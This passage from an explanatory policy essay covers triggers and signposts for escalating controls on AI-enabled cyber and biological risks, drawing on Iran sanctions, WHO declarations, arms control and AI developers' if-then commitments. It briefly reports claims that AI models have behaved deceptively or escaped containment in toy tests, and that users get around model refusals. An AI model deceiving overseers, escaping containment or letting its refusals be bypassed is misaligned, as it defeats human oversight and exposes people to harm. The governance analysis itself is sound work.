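A government has to recalculate *p* at each step, because *p* depends on the measures already in place. Before licensing, *p* is the probability that security will fail with only customer vetting in place. Before surveillance, it is the probability that security will fail *despite* licensing, which should be lower if licensing works. Without this correction, the same four readings could take a government from customer vetting to surveillance in a single year. To justify surveillance, it would need new evidence, for example that people were building synthesis machines that inspectors couldn't find.

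Each step on a ladder may look small compared with the last, so people could end up under a degree of control they would have rejected at the start. Separate return thresholds for each step reduce this risk. A ladder is also too slow for a sudden jump in the number of capable actors, so a government needs to decide in advance which single event would let it skip a step.

### The signposts at the end of 2026

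We have far more evidence about computing than about pathogens, and most of it supports tightening control. Reports of attacks using AI have more than doubled, AI does more of the work in them, and developers of open-source software have fixed only a fraction of the flaws that AI has found. But better AI coding models could explain all three findings. If each favored failure 2 to 1, three independent findings would raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.47, while three with the same cause would raise it only to 0.18. This evidence seems enough to justify preparation and more funding for repairs, but not a new authority over computing.

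For pathogens, the most direct evidence is the laboratory trial with novices, which found no significant benefit from AI models that are now out of date. This result is a reason to repeat the trial with current models, but it gives little support to either centralized or pluralistic security. Preparation is still worthwhile because it costs little.

The table has no total score. A total would count the same progress in AI several times, and it could hide a bad reading for pathogens behind a good one for software.

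| Signpost | Computing | Pathogens | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-to-defense cost ratio | No single figure; AI help for attackers is getting cheaper, and only 32% of UK businesses have a policy of updating within two weeks | No reliable measurement | How well a fully funded defense would do |
| Number of capable actors | Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks | Righetti's estimate is 89,000, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000; novices gained no significant benefit from mid-2025 models | Whether current models help more |
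| Incident rates | 177 reported attacks with AI by November 17, up from 80 in all of 2025; AI did much or all of the work in 45%, up from 16% | Too few attacks to show a trend | How much of the rise comes from reporting; no AI attack has come close to mass casualties |
| Broad-spectrum defenses | Maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them | No defense yet protects most people against an unfamiliar airborne pathogen | Whether more money and staff would speed up progress |

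## Who reads the signposts, and whether triggers are obeyed

Haasnoot and colleagues want every signpost tied to an institution that can act on it. Even then, someone has to decide that the trigger has fired and others have to do what they promised, and either step can fail. For example, UN sanctions on Iran returned on schedule in 2025, but a year later the Security Council had no independent experts checking whether countries applied them.

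### Four forms of trigger

An *automatic* trigger fires without anyone deciding that it should. For example, US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. This works because everyone can see the price and a false alarm stops trading only briefly. An *expert-declared* trigger fires when specialists judge that the evidence is strong enough, and a *voted* trigger fires when enough members of some body agree. With the fourth form, *in force unless blocked*, the action happens by default and people have to agree to stop it.

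The default matters a great deal when several members hold a veto. Suppose five countries each have a veto and an independent 20 per cent chance of opposing a measure. If the measure needs approval from all five, it passes about 33 per cent of the time. If it takes effect unless all five agree to stop it, they stop it about once in 3,000 times.

### The Iran snapback

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Its designers meant the process for restoring them, known as snapback, to get around vetoes by permanent members of the Security Council, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. If a country in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent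 member could veto that vote.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that on September 19 only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, with nine against. Russia and China also failed to gain six more months, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

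The automatic part took only 30 days. France told the Council that Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, so about six years passed before anyone used the trigger. The three countries may have acted when they did partly because the resolution containing the mechanism was due to expire on October 18, 2025.

Russia and China deny that the snapback was valid, arguing that the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and that the Europeans had broken their own obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The sanctions committee has had no chair in 2026, and Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. On September 17, 2026, they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members supported, according to The National's *Russia and China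 veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The United States accused them of avoiding scrutiny of their own dealings with Iran. Iran maintained in a December 2 letter that the resolution and all its mechanisms had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

The same veto therefore could not stop the sanctions from returning, but it could end their monitors' mandate, because the monitors needed a vote to continue. Anyone who copies the snapback should give the monitors the same default as the measure they monitor, and appoint them before a dispute begins. The agreement should also specify who settles disputes over whether the trigger was valid.

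IAEA inspectors have had no access to key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States struck them in June 2025, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. A trigger for a further response would now have to rely on old measurements.

### The World Health Organization's emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts, whose advice is not binding. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

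Experts can weigh evidence that no formula would cover, but they may hesitate. After Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, WHO's emergency committee three times advised against declaring an emergency before supporting a declaration in July 2019. In January 2020 the committee was divided over Covid, and WHO declared an emergency a week later. But many governments did little until March 11, when WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the International Health Regulations at the time. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021) called February 2020 a lost month.

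Amended regulations, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, add a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". It covers communicable diseases that spread widely between and within countries, exceed what health systems can handle, cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require a stronger international response. A high risk is enough for the first three conditions, so WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full. The new tier gives governments a clearer signal than the improvised announcement of March 2020. But they can still ignore WHO's recommendations, and the United States rejected the amendments.

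### What arms control shows

Arms control agreements offer many more examples. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* compares triggers in nuclear, chemical and biological agreements since 1963, including only those that the United States, Russia or China signed. This selection makes sense, because a trigger does little if the strongest countries never accept it. Schwab wants to find out whether nuclear agreements have a distinctive design that AI governance could copy, but also points out that AI is hard to inspect physically, which limits how much of any design would transfer.

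In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. An agreement scores higher if, for example, inspections begin automatically and the inspected country cannot delay or reject them. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but political conditions explained the exceptions better than danger did. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, a nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, scored 59. The Iran deal scored 49, one of the four highest scores, yet the United States left it three years after it was signed. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, and they measure what each agreement provides for rather than whether countries obeyed.

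Often there is no trigger to obey. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains the database behind these comparisons, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

Some treaties let one country demand an inspection of another. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) says that countries have historically not used this right against a suspect backed by a great power. It proposes that a future AI treaty should send inspectors automatically when monitors detect unusual computing activity, so that no government would have to make an accusation. That would remove one political obstacle, but somebody would still have to define "unusual", and a country could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

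| Form | Who can stop it | Likely failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nobody, once the reading is in | It fires on a bad measurement | Cheap, reversible steps with a signpost that everyone accepts |
| Expert-declared | The experts, or the official they advise | They wait too long, or governments ignore them | Evidence that requires judgment |
| Voted | A veto-holder or a large enough minority | A missed alarm | Large steps that are hard to undo |
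| In force unless blocked | Only a large enough group acting together | A false alarm, or a dispute over whether it was valid | Expiry dates, return triggers and steps that a known opponent would veto |

A single plan can use several kinds of trigger. For DNA synthesis, extra audits could start automatically when too many disguised test orders succeed. Licensing could begin 30 days after experts declare it due, unless the legislature blocks it. General surveillance should require a vote to start and further votes to continue, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

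### If-then commitments

AI developers have experimented with triggers of their own. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delaying release or further development if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls capability X a *tripwire capability* in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his example, an AI model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

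The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that could deserve this kind of preparation.

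Such a commitment can appeal both to people who expect the danger soon, because they get safeguards soon, and to people who think it is far away, because they expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would be to have novices build and release a real weapon, which is out of the question. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory work, as in the 2025 trial with novices, but that is slow and expensive. Most developers therefore use simpler tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them probably cannot replace an expert, but one that does well may still be unable to guide somebody through the work.

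*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also points out that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better methods than the testers did. Developers therefore need a margin, with safeguards due when a model gets close to the tripwire. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes refining the thresholds by tracking capabilities that come before the dangerous one.

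### What developers did with their commitments

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind, and each discussed pausing deployment or development if safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Under it, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

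A serious argument for that condition is that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, perhaps from a company with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" for this situation. He also warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

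But the condition makes the pledge much weaker. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even though competition then gives them the strongest reason to cut corners. Each might be willing to stop if the other did, but a company's own policy cannot bind its rival. The forum post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have governments make the commitment to one another instead. Commenters on the proposal asked whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop", and how countries would verify that the others were complying. These objections predate Anthropic's change, but they apply to any if-then commitment that waits for a dangerous capability to appear.

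OpenAI, by contrast, named GPT-6 Astra on September 1, 2026, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its policy, and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The reasoning is that most customers can use the model safely if it refuses requests for help with advanced cyberattacks.

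The trigger fired, and the company announced it even though this limited what it could sell. But the required response had changed since 2024. That year, OpenAI's policy allowed further development only if a model's risk after safeguards was "high" or below, and release only if it was "medium" or below. A 2025 revision allowed work on models with Critical capabilities to continue once the safeguards met a sufficient standard. Restricting the features may have been adequate under either version, because the old limits also counted risk after safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, since the company chose the threshold, tested the model and decided which safeguards were enough. Users have often found ways around a model's refusals, according to Carnegie's paper, so the restrictions have to keep working after release.

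### Why warnings fail

Governments can miss a danger even when the evidence has reached them. Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, studied what American officials knew before the Japanese attack of December 7, 1941. They had decoded Japanese diplomatic messages, including a request to Japan's consulate in Honolulu for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. That signal seems obvious in hindsight, but at the time it was mixed with similar requests about other ports and other irrelevant or misleading information, which Wohlstetter called noise. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii detected the approaching aircraft, but an officer assumed they were American bombers due from California.

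A calculation shows why officials hesitate to act on warnings. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports of possible attack plans and one is real. Its analysts flag 90 per cent of real plans and 2 per cent of false ones. They will flag about 20 false reports, so a flagged report has only about a 4 per cent chance of being real. Officials who ignore a flag will therefore nearly always be right, but ignoring the real one would be catastrophic.

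In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argues that intelligence failures recur because the problem is mostly political and psychological. In the best-known cases, the leaders who received the analysis usually made the worst mistakes, rather than the people who collected or analyzed the information. Leaders interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe, and reorganizing an agency does not remove the ambiguity. Lowering the threshold for a warning doesn't solve the problem either. Analysts may miss fewer threats, but frequent false alarms can teach leaders to ignore warnings.

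A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if the government responds and the attackers give up. Before blaming the monitors, officials should therefore investigate why the expected attack never came.

Thresholds can also loosen over time. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, to pause AI development if an AI behaved deceptively, escaped containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act as an agent. The post argues that AI models have now done all these things or come close, and that companies should pause as if they had made the commitment then. It says a company should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous.

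This is a useful test of whether people have simply become used to a danger, but it doesn't show that the thresholds they imagined were right. An escape in a toy example may have seemed alarming in 2020 because nobody knew what it would look like, and researchers have since learned more about which behavior matters. They can justifiably raise a threshold if they have evidence that it was too low. Passing it without incident is weak evidence of that, for the same reason that a quiet decade is weak evidence.

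Small increases to a trigger can add up to a long delay, even if no single increase looks reckless. Suppose officials set a trigger at 125 capable actors and raise it by a quarter each year because there has been no attack. After six years it stands at about 477. In the earlier example, where the number of capable actors doubled every ten months, that trigger would fire about 19 months too late.

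### When someone wants a particular reading

Monitors can also distort a signpost on purpose. A security agency that would gain staff and powers if a trigger fired has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Even unproven suspicion can do damage. When the 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, critics of WHO's decision to declare it a pandemic pointed to WHO advisers' ties to drug companies. A later independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but the dispute gave people a reason to distrust the next declaration.

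Those who would lose from a trigger have an incentive to delay or conceal the evidence for it. A country that reports a new disease quickly may face travel bans, as South Africa did after its scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid in 2021. The next country may delay its report if it expects the same punishment. Governments can weaken this incentive by compensating countries or laboratories that report early, and by making penalties for concealment much larger than the losses from reporting.

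Attackers can also use a published trigger to work out where to stop. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people split a larger sum into deposits just below that amount. Congress made the splitting a crime in itself. States can likewise stay below a trigger. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the 2015 nuclear deal's limit of 3.67 per cent but short of the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. A response that began only at 90 per cent would have let Iran get very close to a bomb.

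The public cannot hold officials to a secret trigger, so it is better to publish the trigger and keep only the measurement details secret. For example, a government could announce that it will require licensing if more than a tenth of disguised DNA orders succeed, without revealing which sequences the testers order or when. It should also treat any attempt to stay just below a trigger as a signal in itself.

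### Protecting the trigger

The people who measure a signpost should not gain or lose much from the result, and no single monitor should be able to decide it. Suppose three independent monitors each detect a real crossing of the threshold 80 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. The last two columns show what happens if somebody takes control of one monitor.

| The trigger fires if | Real crossing | No crossing | Real crossing, one monitor always silent | No crossing, one monitor always raises the alarm |
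|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single monitor raises the alarm | 80% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Any of the three does | 99% | 27% | 96% | 100% |
| At least two of the three do | 90% | 3% | 64% | 19% |
| All three do | 51% | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |

Of the rules considered here, only two out of three prevents a single corrupt monitor from either blocking the trigger or firing it at will. The advantage shrinks if the monitors use the same data or depend on the same government for money. Betts also saw a risk that leaders presented with competing analyses may simply choose the one they like. A voting rule fixed in advance makes this harder.

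Rivals can monitor each other. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Rivals have a strong incentive to look for violations, though they may also invent them. A neutral body is more useful when countries have to accept an accusation. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that institutional bodies handle nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections in their data, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. A panel with one monitor from each rival side and one neutral member would combine both strengths.

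France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States could monitor the sanctions on Iran themselves, as some countries did for North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring there, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). No veto could stop them from gathering information, but Russia, China and Iran would almost certainly reject the findings, so this is a poor substitute for monitors whom both sides accepted in advance.

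It is especially important that AI companies' models are evaluated by people with no stake in the result. A developer's own monitoring can fail without any dishonesty, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in. Outside testers need access to models before release, funding that does not depend on a favorable result, and the right to publish their disagreements with the developer. Karnofsky likewise thinks that if-then commitments will eventually need qualified external auditors and regulation to work.

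Officials still need a way to override a trigger fixed in advance, since the measurement may be wrong or circumstances may have changed. The official who overrides it should publish the reason, the evidence that would change the decision, and the date by which the override ends. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, set a fair example of publishing the reason when he declared mpox an international emergency in 2022. He said openly that his committee had not agreed and explained why he was acting. After several overrides, the record would show whether officials were correcting a bad threshold or avoiding an unwelcome one.

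Changing a trigger's threshold should also count as overriding it. Otherwise a company or government could keep a perfect record of obeying its triggers by moving each one shortly before reaching it. A simple protection is to wait at least the lead time of the triggered action before a weaker threshold takes effect, and to keep the old one in force until then.
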